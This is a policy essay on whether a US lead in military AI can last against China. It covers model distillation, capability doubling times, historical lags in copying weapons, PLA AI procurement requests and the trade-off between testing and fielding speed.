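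Distillation is a way to learn from a model whose weights are secret. Engineers ask a strong model (the teacher) many questions and record its answers, ideally with its reasoning. They then train another model (the student) to produce similar answers. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) compares a Stanford project that cost $600 with the training of Meta's Llama model, which cost $82,000. The comparison understates the cost of distillation, because the Stanford team started from Llama itself and so needed the more expensive model first.

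The House committee says federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 was distilled, and nobody has shown publicly how much of China's progress depends on distillation. Distillation is also much harder when a developer restricts access to its model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

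AI methods spread through published research and as researchers move. Researchers posted nearly 45,000 AI papers on the main open server in 2025, up from about 12,500 in 2021. American institutions' share of top AI researchers fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while China's rose from 11 to 28 per cent. Nearly all of the roughly 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that rivalled the best American ones in January 2025, had studied at Chinese universities. But Wang notes that American pay and computing power still attract many Chinese researchers.

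### Chinese defence researchers and American models

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had trained their own AI systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. The story, which AsiaOne published as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), draws on more than 80 academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases.

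Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which handles intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted an AI model that could work with sensitive military software, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for a system that monitors social media.

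Other military researchers used distillation to shrink models. The PLA's National University of Defence Technology described an image-processing model small enough for a drone to use after losing communications. The Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on field hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Shrinking a model is ordinary engineering, and the larger model used to train the smaller one can just as well be Chinese.

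Papers and patents are good evidence of what researchers are trying, but not of what units have received. The two American models named in the story were far from the frontier. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest of its generation. If models like these are good enough for the researchers' purposes, a lead of a few months at the frontier gives the United States little advantage in that work.

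### Thirty days to field a model

Hegseth's order to field commercial models within 30 days of public release implies that a model's military advantage fades quickly. Dotterrer supports this approach, arguing that each week a model spends in testing or integration gives rivals another week to catch up. His argument has some merit because rivals can study a public model from the day of its release. A month of testing therefore shortens the lead by roughly a month, at least if the untested model works.

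But 30 days leaves little time for evaluation. CAISI took 22 days after GLM-5.2's release to finish assessing it. A military that spent as long on similar tests would have eight days left to find out whether ordinary crews notice the model's mistakes and how it behaves when an enemy feeds it false information. It would also have to connect the model to existing software. The House committee warns that companies may need months to replace a model embedded in their products.

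To gain time, Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place liaison officers inside AI companies. When they saw an important new ability coming, they would arrange exclusive access before the public release. Three months of early access would allow three months of trials without using up any of the 30 days. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is a partial precedent. Cyber defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before a comparable open-weight model appeared. However, companies might resist delaying sales, and the Pentagon might not use the extra time for testing.

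### When capability doubles

Faster progress makes each model obsolete sooner, but it also makes a lead of a given length more valuable. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lag of six months leaves the follower behind by a factor of

2^(6/*d*)

| Doubling time, *d* | Factor after 6 months | Factor after 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 2 | 2.8 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 4.8 |
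| 3 months | 4 | 8 |
| 2 months | 8 | 23 |

A model's time horizon, a common measure of capability, is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The analyst scaling01 estimates that time horizons in software engineering double about every four months. In November 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, found signs of even faster progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, it calculated that OpenAI's base models' errors in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

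If a doubling time of four months fell to two and the lag stayed at six months, the gap would grow from a factor of about three to a factor of eight. But if Chinese companies sped up as much as American ones, they might match each American model in half the time, which would leave the gap at a factor of about three.

An eightfold lead in task length also does not necessarily make a force eight times as effective. If both sides' models can reliably spot a ship in a satellite image, one model's ability to write a much longer computer program matters little for that job. The lead matters more for jobs that neither side can yet do well, such as finding flaws in an enemy's network or planning a long operation. A model that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough for most military uses.

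When progress is faster, testing also leaves units further behind the newest model. After three months of tests, they receive a model about 84 per cent as capable as the newest one if capability doubles every 12 months, but only 50 per cent as capable if it doubles every three months.

### Could AI research make the lead grow?

METR thinks most of the acceleration at Anthropic probably comes from AI helping with the research. A company with better models could then use them to improve its models faster and pull further ahead, even if its initial advantage in speed were modest. For example, if American models doubled in capability every three months and Chinese models every four, a six-month gap, measured by how long ago American models were at the current Chinese level, would grow to nine months after a year. The American advantage in capability would grow from a factor of four to eight.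 In July scaling01 found that Anthropic's models were gaining 25 points a year on Epoch's index, compared with 16 for Zhipu and 14 for Moonshot, though the Anthropic figure relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

This feedback could weaken for several reasons. Chinese companies can use AI in their own research, including open models only a few months behind the best. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, and AI researchers cannot quickly build more chip factories. A shortage of chips would slow China more than the United States, but even American companies would eventually have more ideas than they could test. Finally, the gains METR measured are on well-specified tasks, and much research is harder to specify.

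Even if the lead in research kept growing, little of it might reach the battlefield. A better model does not give a drone a stronger battery or a ship more missiles. Units still need secure networks, suitable data and time to practise. In the formula above, a growing *u* can cancel out a growing *g*, for instance if new models arrive faster than the armed forces can absorb them. Companies may also keep their strongest models for their own research or restrict them because of the risks. The feedback is most likely to produce a military advantage in cyber operations, where software can carry out much of an operation.

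### The longer leads

A lead in any one model probably lasts less than a year, but a lead in computing supply can last much longer, because a rival can copy a method much more easily than it can build an advanced chip industry. Washington could give up some of this lead by approving more chip exports. The armed forces also need chips that work in vehicles and aircraft, and enough power to run them.

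Skill at integration is also hard to copy. Dotterrer points out that engineers who adapt models to military problems rely on knowledge of a particular organisation, which does not spread through published papers. The US Army trains officers for this work, but those in its AI Scholars program have had worse promotion results than the Army as a whole. Losing a few of them could harm the Army more than getting a new model a month late.

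The ability to replace models safely may be the most useful advantage when progress is fast. A force can prepare for a new model before it exists by collecting test cases from exercises and past failures, and by keeping the old version ready in case the new one does worse. Collecting these cases may take years, but running a model through them could take days. A rival that distils the model does not get the tests. If capability doubles every three months, a force that cut its checks from three months to three weeks without making them less thorough could give its units models about 1.7 times as capable as they would otherwise have.

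## How fast does China follow in military technology?

China's best AI models trail American ones by months, but its fighter engines have trailed by decades. If military AI turns out to be as hard to copy as a fighter engine, an early American lead could last for years. Scholars disagree about how much time copying has saved China in developing other kinds of weapons.

### The advantage of coming second

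The economist Alexander Gerschenkron argued that backwardness can be an advantage, because a late developer can save time and money by borrowing what the pioneers had to invent. Japan did this before the First World War. In 1905 most of its warships were British-made, but by 1913 it had two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to its absorption of foreign technology. *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes China as a successful "fast follower" that now leads in several technologies.

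*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that the follower's advantage has shrunk because weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. Any two components may interfere with each other, for instance by corroding where they touch, and a thousand times as many components means about a million times as many pairs. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has also become more complex, growing from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

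A copier therefore needs what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, machines and skilled workers required to use what it has learned. Spies told the Soviet Union how the Americans made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. The Soviet Union overcame this obstacle in the early 1980s by secretly buying suitable equipment from a Japanese and a Norwegian company.

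Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning people learn it from experience and cannot fully write it down. The United States once forgot how to make Fogbank, a secret material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Relearning it took ten years and more than $90 million. Hackers from China took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth fighters. But in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli points out that stolen designs may be out of date or leave out how to make the materials. Capturing one engineer would not help much either, since more than 6,000 worked on the F-35.

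### Battleships and stealth fighters

To test their argument, Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's response to HMS Dreadnought with China's pursuit of the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Germany had only slightly more than a decade of experience building battleships, and its navy had ignored reports of the new British design and obstructed German research on turbines. Gilli and Gilli estimate that Germany still caught up in three to five years, partly because it could use its civilian industry. The steelmaker Krupp, for example, made six-inch armour that was about as good as eight-inch British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45 per cent of British ones.

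China had much more help. Its economy grew about 32-fold between 1991 and 2017, Western aerospace companies set up factories there, and it obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. But the J-20, which China commissioned in 2017, was easier to detect than the F-22 from the sides and rear, and had weaker engines and problems with its flight software. Each aircraft entered service about 20 years after its programme began, so copying seems to have saved China little time.

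The evidence on cost is weaker. Gilli and Gilli put China's saving at 14 to 20 per cent per aircraft. But they quote prices of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, which imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent. These prices also largely leave out research and development, where a copier should save the most.

Their comparison also applies a stricter standard to China than to Germany. Germany's first ship of the new type, SMS Nassau, had old-fashioned piston engines, and Germany had no turbine-driven battleship in service until 1912. If a J-20 with interim engines does not count as catching up, neither does Nassau, and Germany took six years to catch up. That is still half the time China took to field even the inferior J-20.

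The political scientist Robert Farley thinks the argument could overturn the usual view of military technology. In The Diplomat's *Is China’s Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019), he notes that it implies the first mover's advantage may be growing. But he objects that many of the weapons whose spread worries people, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master than a stealth fighter.

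Horowitz, whom the article had criticised, responded to it with Shahryar Pasandideh later that year, and the Gillis replied in the same exchange (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019, *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers*). Horowitz had written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. In his adoption-capacity theory, much of the difficulty lies in reorganising a force to use them. On that view, China's progress depends less on the J-20's faults than on how well its air force learns to fight with the aircraft. The two theories are compatible, since a rival may need a decade to build an aircraft and another to learn to use it.

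### How long China has taken

The lags in this table run from first American service to first Chinese service. The PLA seldom announces when a system becomes operational, so some Chinese dates are approximate.

| Technology | United States | China | Lag in years | Chinese version at entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth fighter of any kind | 1983 (F-117) | 2017 (J-20) | 34 | More agile, but could not attack ground targets |
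| Stealth fighter for air combat | 2005 (F-22) | 2017 (J-20) | 12 | Easier to detect, with weaker engines |
| High-thrust fighter engine | 1976 (F100) | about 2010 (WS-10) | about 34 | Much less reliable than foreign engines |
| Engine for supersonic flight without afterburners | 2005 (F119) | unclear (WS-15) | about 20 or more | Unknown |
| Carrier with steam or newer catapults | 1954 (USS Hancock) | 2025 (Fujian) | 71 | Far more advanced than the 1954 ship |
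| Carrier with electromagnetic catapults | 2017 (USS Gerald R. Ford) | 2025 (Fujian) | 8 | Smaller and not nuclear-powered |
| Armed drone | 2001 (Predator) | by 2014 (GJ-1) | at most 13 | Like the Predator, when the Americans already had the larger Reaper |
| Global satellite navigation | 1995 (GPS) | 2020 (BeiDou) | 25 | Broadly comparable, after a regional service from 2012 |

A long lag does not always mean that a weapon is hard to copy, because the follower may have started late:

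lag = delay in starting + follower's development time − leader's development time

The American F-22 programme began in about 1985 and China's J-20 programme about 12 years later. Both took roughly 20 years, so China's later start accounts for the whole 12-year lag. This is a reason to doubt that China will lag similarly in AI, which it began to pursue at about the same time as the United States.

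The fighter engine is different because China has worked hard on it since the 1980s, spending some $22 billion between 2010 and 2015. At one point its copies of a Russian fighter reportedly needed engine overhauls every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the original. China has since made progress. A J-20 with Chinese engines made its public debut in 2021, according to *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A* (Li, 2026).

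The WS-15 engine, which first ran in 2006, is more powerful than the older WS-10 family and should let the J-20 cruise at supersonic speed without afterburners. On 4 December 2026, two upgraded J-20As rehearsed for the Zhuhai air show with WS-10-family engines. *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) suggests that the WS-15 may still have problems, or that China may consider the latest WS-10 good enough. It is unclear how many aircraft have the WS-15.

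China had built about 500 J-20s by mid-2026 despite their weaker engines, while the United States stopped at fewer than 200 F-22s, though it also has hundreds of F-35s. The Gillis argue in The Diplomat that being second-best may be of little use in a contest between stealth and radar, because tiny defects can expose an aircraft. Three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch were enough to expose one American stealth aircraft. This is a good reason to prefer one F-22 to one J-20, but a larger fleet can cover more places and replace its losses.

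China caught up faster on catapults by skipping steam catapults, which it never put into service and so never had to replace. Chomsky, in *U.S. Department of War report outlines Chinese military growth and security risks*, reports that China commissioned Fujian, its third carrier and the first with catapults, on 5 November 2025. The first two launch aircraft from a ramp, from which the J-15 fighter could take off only with half its fuel or half its missiles. A catapult removes much of that limit.

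Drones came sooner partly because the first armed models needed neither a powerful engine nor a pilot's life-support system. Drones can also be less reliable. The Gillis note that a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, but a force might buy a cheap drone that fails on one flight in ten.

The war in Ukraine has shown that Mauro Gilli was premature in telling Gady in 2019 that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". He was right that simple countermeasures work against drones, but an army can afford to lose most of its drones if they are cheap enough. China has also moved on to more demanding designs. In November 2026 it showed the first live-fire strike by the GJ-11, a stealthy combat drone that can fly with J-16 and J-20 fighters (Newdick 2026, *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*). The US Navy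 flew a similar prototype from a carrier in 2013 but never put it into production.

### What China's own firsts have bought

China was the first country to field a ballistic missile designed to hit ships at sea. The Soviet Union had tested one in the 1970s but did not deploy it. In December 2010 the American commander in the Pacific said the Chinese missile, the DF-21D, had reached an early operational stage. In October 2019 China paraded the DF-17, which carries a hypersonic glider. The glider separates from its rocket and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. The US Army had planned to field its own glider by 2023 but missed that date.

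The United States stayed out of this race partly by choice. Until August 2019, a treaty with Russia barred it from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which covers both Chinese weapons. China had not signed the treaty. The American navy could also attack ships with aircraft and submarines, so it had less need for a missile like the DF-21D. China's lead in these missiles is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the United States could have matched them.

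It is also uncertain how well the DF-21D would work. A ballistic missile takes about 12 minutes to fly 1,500 kilometres, and a carrier at 30 knots can move 11 kilometres in that time. If the crew launches on a sighting that is half an hour old, the carrier may be 39 kilometres from where the satellite or aircraft detected it when the missile arrives. The missile can correct its course near the end, but only if it can find the ship. It is thus one part of the kind of reconnaissance-strike complex that Ogarkov's officers described.

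China and the United States have not fought, so the main benefit of China's missiles so far has been their effect on American plans. The US Navy has spent heavily on missile defence and is buying tanker drones so that its fighters can fly from carriers farther away, though it still sends carriers to the western Pacific. In their interview with Gady, the Gillis accept that such missiles can be much cheaper than the ships they threaten. But Mauro Gilli argues that since China is building carriers too, either it doubts its missiles or it is wasting money. China may instead want missiles to keep American carriers away from its coast, and its own carriers for distant operations against countries without such missiles.

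China's lead in anti-ship ballistic missiles has also become less useful, even though China has not used them in combat. From late 2023 the Houthis in Yemen fired Iranian-designed anti-ship ballistic missiles at ships in and around the Red Sea. These were cruder than China's DF-21D, but American crews shot some of them down and gained their first combat experience against such missiles.

China's hypersonic gliders probably add less than their speed suggests, because China already had many ordinary ballistic missiles that could reach American bases in Japan. Gliders are most useful against targets with good missile defences, because they fly lower and can change course. In 2024 the United States and Japan agreed to jointly develop an interceptor for them. Until they field one, China has a lead, but it matters mainly against the best-defended targets.

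### Nine thousand requests for AI

The best public evidence on what AI the PLA wants comes from its requests for proposals, notices that invite companies to bid for work. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find these requests in a larger collection, then read many of them themselves. They focused on command, intelligence, communications and cyber operations, and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later work.

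The PLA asked for help with tasks in every domain of war. Many requests were for ways to detect American ships and submarines. These came more than a decade after the DF-21D anti-ship missile appeared, so the PLA was evidently not satisfied with its ability to find targets. Another request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other requests were for software to predict social unrest from news and social media, or to interfere with satellite communications.

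The PLA's requests mostly had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months after the contract was signed. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply and does not expect all of them to work. It also seems to want help from companies outside the traditional arms industry, but many of the requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out new firms.

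Hvylya's *China’s Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*, which summarizes a *Foreign Affairs* article by the same researchers, says American procurement cannot match this pace. That may be true, but a Chinese deadline for a small prototype is not comparable with the time the Pentagon takes to buy a finished system. A fair comparison would look at prototypes from both countries and count how many of each reached ordinary units.

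The requests cannot provide that count because they do not show whether a company met its deadline, whether its product worked or whether the PLA adopted it. If one request in ten led to a tool that units use, there would be about 900 of them, but if one in a hundred did, there would be about 90. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot measure adoption. They had no classified documents and found no requests for major weapons, so the PLA's most important AI projects are probably missing. Outsiders would find it hard to check their examples because the original notices are no longer online and the researchers withhold references to individual ones.

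The study is therefore good evidence that the PLA is experimenting widely, but only weak evidence about *v*, the time the PLA needs before units can rely on a new model. A prototype built in three months might take another three years to reach a whole force, as the slow spread of the Geran's modem in Russia suggests.

### Is AI more like an engine or a drone?

AI models themselves are probably at least as easy to copy as the drone. Training one takes a lot of tacit knowledge, as the Gillis would expect, but Chinese companies evidently have enough of it. A copied model file also works exactly like the original, which may not be true of a copied turbine blade. The PLA can also use models that Chinese companies have built for civilian customers, and it has requested DeepSeek's in some cases.

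The chips are more like the engine, because making the best ones takes very precise machines and long experience. China has not yet been able to get either with money alone. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was seeking chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

Integration falls between the two, depending on what other systems the AI needs. A tool that summarises foreign news needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, but one that finds ships for a missile crew needs satellites, secure links, a common way of recording positions, and software that passes on a target within minutes. Gilli and Gilli expected that putting AI into weapons would require knowledge of many fields and a lot of trial and error. China's record with flight software supports their view, since faults in the J-15's controls caused several fatal accidents.

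But the PLA could often start with simpler systems, where mistakes do less harm. If a swarm of cheap drones loses contact with its controller, engineers can try again the next day. The same fault in a stealth fighter could kill a pilot and ground the fleet. China would also be fighting near its own coast, where it has more sensors and shorter communication links, so it may not need to match the worldwide network that the Americans spent decades building. A reasonable guess is that China will follow within a year or two in simple military uses of AI, and take much longer to connect AI reliably to its most complex weapons.

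Command culture may be harder to copy than either. PLA writers use "peace disease" to mean the bad habits of a force that has not fought for a long time. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines whether the PLA is ready for battle. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. The PLA's own press has complained for years that some commanders cannot judge a situation, make a decision or deal with the unexpected.

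AI that supports decisions appeals to the PLA partly because the PLA, as Probasco and colleagues note, does not trust its officers' judgement. A tool that helps a distant headquarters direct its units suits a centralised force and requires little reorganisation, so the PLA might adopt it faster than the Americans. But an officer who struggles to make decisions may also struggle to recognise bad advice. He would be in particular trouble if jamming cut him off from both headquarters and the AI.

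More realistic exercises could help, but only if commanders let junior officers make decisions and report failures honestly. China cannot acquire either habit by copying a model. Some PLA writers also doubt that AI is reliable enough for combat, which is one reason China may choose to let the Americans discover its faults first.

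## Would fielding lightly tested AI give the United States a meaningful advantage over China?

Chinese companies usually match an American AI model within months, so a longer American lead would have to come from how widely and how well military units use AI. Skipping tests could help only if testing is what keeps AI from those units and most of the tools work when they arrive.

### The case for speed

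Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, argues in The Cipher Brief that once both sides have models that are "good enough", the advantage goes to the one that deploys them faster, gives them better data and connects them to its command systems. He says a three-month lead in model quality "can disappear quickly" if the rival is better at putting AI to work. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* makes a similar argument about China, which is good at moving commercial technology into its armed forces on a large scale. The United States cannot copy China's political system, but on this view it could get ahead through faster cycles of learning, integrating and replacing what fails.

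*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives a more persuasive reason to start early. A force cannot rewrite its doctrine, retrain its units and build drone factories quickly, so starting after a war with China begins may be too late.

These are all reasons to adopt AI quickly, but none of them requires skipping tests. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wants the Pentagon to modernise testing without gutting it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute article recommends continuous evaluation wherever officials waive a requirement, so that hidden problems don't build up and cause a programme to fail when it is most needed. Estes himself thinks the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and "trusted operational use".

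President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. In it he promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary and told agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". The memorandum also requires rigorous testing, but Trump gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods, and he made a planned AI test range depend on funding. A unit that received a new model in July would have had it for about three months before the standard methods were due.

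### The case for testing

Kane and Chaudhry, who think the side that uses AI more widely will win the competition, argue that rushing can make AI spread more slowly. They expect operators to distrust a model, and then bypass it in the field, if nobody has identified how it fails. A force could therefore deliver a tool before its rival does and still fall behind in using it.

Steckler describes two cases of bypassing. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using AI in combat. Earlier, the Army had spent a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, and some units left the drones behind when they deployed. These cases only partly support Kane and Chaudhry. Steckler attributes the captain's caution to a lack of doctrine and training, and the Shadow was a familiar drone that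 didn't suit the job. Better tests might have shown sooner that the Shadow was unsuitable, but they would not have trained the ship's crew.

Military operators evidently do not always wait for proof that an AI tool is accurate. The military's main AI platform, Palantir's Maven, combines satellite images, radar and other data and helps to identify targets. In evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, it identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry know of no newer public figures. Use of Maven has nevertheless surged this year, so too much trust in AI may be as big a danger as too little.

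The 2024 figures give a rough idea of how much checking such a tool needs. Out of 1,000 objects, the tool would get about 400 wrong and the analysts about 160. To match analysts working alone, human reviewers would have to catch 60 per cent of the tool's mistakes without adding any of their own. The tool may still be worth having, because reviewers could work much faster than the analysts.

The Pentagon has few people to do independent checks. GAO found that only three of ten authorised posts in Responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, were filled in February. One aim of the approach is to speed adoption by overcoming users' hesitancy, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 planned efforts were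 incomplete in April, and that the council that coordinates them did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The department accepted GAO's recommendations, but officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation (Bot Mutiny, *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026).

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. In three cases, respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The department has reported 378 uses, so ten are too few to generalise from. These findings show that the Pentagon would struggle to notice bad AI, but they don't show that its AI is bad.

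The operational test office has shrunk too. Kane and Chaudhry say that Hegseth's 2025 order cut its staff by about half, while Steckler puts the cut at nearly 74 per cent. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate models and a committee to oversee AI, but by August the department had missed the deadlines for all three.

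### What 2026 has shown so far

AI helped American forces choose targets faster in the war with Iran, which began in February. Steckler cites an intelligence official who said computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process daily from under 100 to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000. The campaign's opening pace was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

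American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. If the official's figure is right, they could process targets about 15 times as fast as they struck them. By then, the pace of strikes was probably limited more by something else, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or the time commanders needed to approve strikes. Steckler concludes that the extra speed brought neither strategic success nor a change in how America fights.

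Nobody has published the AI's accuracy record. A strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, many of them children. Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a distinct AI error. But a system that processes targets faster gives people less time to notice that the data are old.

Progress elsewhere was slower than Hegseth had ordered. The department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, and by mid-August had said nothing about their status. Hegseth had announced plans to use the Grok model on military networks by 20 January, but it joined the department's main AI portal, along with ChatGPT, only on 31 August, more than seven months later (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The target was 30 days from a model's public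 release.

The Pentagon is also phasing out Claude, the Anthropic model that helped in Iran. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. By September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Much of what crews learned about Maven will still apply after the switch, but less of what they learned about Claude's particular mistakes will.

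In November the department declined to say who was running the Maven program. An anonymous source quoted in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) said that Maven's director had left the post and that several other senior jobs in the AI office were empty. Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone efforts. Two months later, project leaders issued a memo with near-term deadlines for the new command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

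### Why Iran is a poor guide to China

The campaign against Iran is weak evidence for skipping tests. If anything, it shows what a force can do with a tool after years of practice. Maven had been in development since 2017, and soldiers had used it in exercises and compared it with human analysts. Claude was a recent addition to a platform that its users already knew.

The campaign against Iran is even weaker evidence of an edge over China. Iran could not stop American aircraft from hitting thousands of targets, so the campaign mostly showed how quickly the Americans could choose among targets they could reach. Choosing faster would help much less in a war where Chinese missiles kept American aircraft and ships at a distance.

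China would also do more to disrupt the AI. The Cipher Brief notes that most military AI needs a network connection, which an enemy would quickly try to cut, and that the military can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud. China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that AI depends on many opportunities for training, while war is rare and unpredictable. Forty days of strikes on one country provide plenty of data, but mostly about that country.

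Finally, the United States would have been far stronger than Iran even without AI. Whether AI tools give it an advantage over China depends on how much more American units gain from them than Chinese units gain from their own, and the Iran campaign provides no evidence about Chinese gains.

### How much of the delay is testing?

Steckler lists eight barriers to military AI, and testing is only one of them. The others include technical limits, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry and the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing units. The reported times for some of the steps are long:

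| Step | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising software to run on a service's network | 3 to 6 months or longer | Courtney |
| The same | 12 to 18 months in some cases | Kane and Chaudhry |
| Security clearance for an engineer | most of a year | Kane and Chaudhry |
| Accrediting a Pentagon computing facility | 6 to 18 months, or over 2 years if classified or complex | Kane and Chaudhry |
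| Testing and approving a drone in Ukraine before 2022 | 1 to 2 years | Steckler |
| The same in wartime | as little as 2 weeks | Steckler |

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes the network authorisation as incompatible with the 30-day target. This authorisation is a security review of whether software would endanger the network, so a tool can pass even if it does its job badly. Skipping user trials would therefore not remove this delay. Suppose user trials take three months and authorisation takes 12. Skipping the trials saves no time if the two run simultaneously, and three months out of 15 if the trials come first.

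Funding and contracting problems also cause delays. Lackey describes the lack of funding in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026), and Kane and Chaudhry call the testing and computing plans in Memorandum 11 aspirational until Congress pays for them. Two officials from the Replicator drone programme told Steckler that bureaucracy had held it back. The programme had no budget line of its own and had to use the services' existing contracts, and two offices shared responsibility for buying its main drone. Congress can also delay programmes. In Demarest's *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (2022), an official complains that this happened to Maven.

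Testing does sometimes take years. In 2012 the Navy hired Northrop Grumman to build an unmanned helicopter, the MQ-8C Fire Scout, to meet an urgent need. It flew the next year but was not cleared for operations until 2019, after further development and assessment. Accidents grounded the fleet in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give it up. The time spent testing the Fire Scout is hard to separate from the time spent fixing it. The problems with the THAAD missile-defence system had a clearer cause. Its tests began in 1995, and after years of failures its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame.

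Some delay comes from repeating tests. If the Air Force certifies an AI model that predicts engine failures, the Navy's testers don't have to read the results before starting their own evaluation. Courtney wants common standards of evidence, which would save time without removing any useful tests. Kane and Chaudhry would give provisional security approval to models that change often, but keep a separate, independent check of whether they work. Either reform looks like a less risky way to save months than skipping trials.

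### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that skipping tests gets a tool into service six months sooner, that the chance of war with China is 3 per cent a year, and that a hidden defect takes 24 months to find and fix. These numbers are invented to show how the trade-off works.

The chance that war begins in the six months saved is about 1.5 per cent. The chance that it begins during the 24 months in which a defect could remain is 1 − 0.97², or 5.9 per cent. Let *q* be the added chance of a serious defect because nobody tested the tool. Let *h* be the harm the defect does in a war, divided by the gain from having the tool in a war. Skipping the tests pays if

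1.5% > 5.9% × *q* × *h*

so *q* × *h* must be below about a quarter. If skipping tests adds a 10 per cent chance of a serious defect, it pays as long as the harm is less than about two and a half times the gain. If it adds a 40 per cent chance, the harm has to be less than about two-thirds of the gain.

If a defect makes a tool useless, or operators stop using it, *h* is about 1, because the force loses the gain it would have had from a working version. Skipping tests is then worthwhile only if it adds less than a one-in-four chance of a serious defect. If the tool also gets friendly troops killed, *h* is higher and the acceptable chance is lower.

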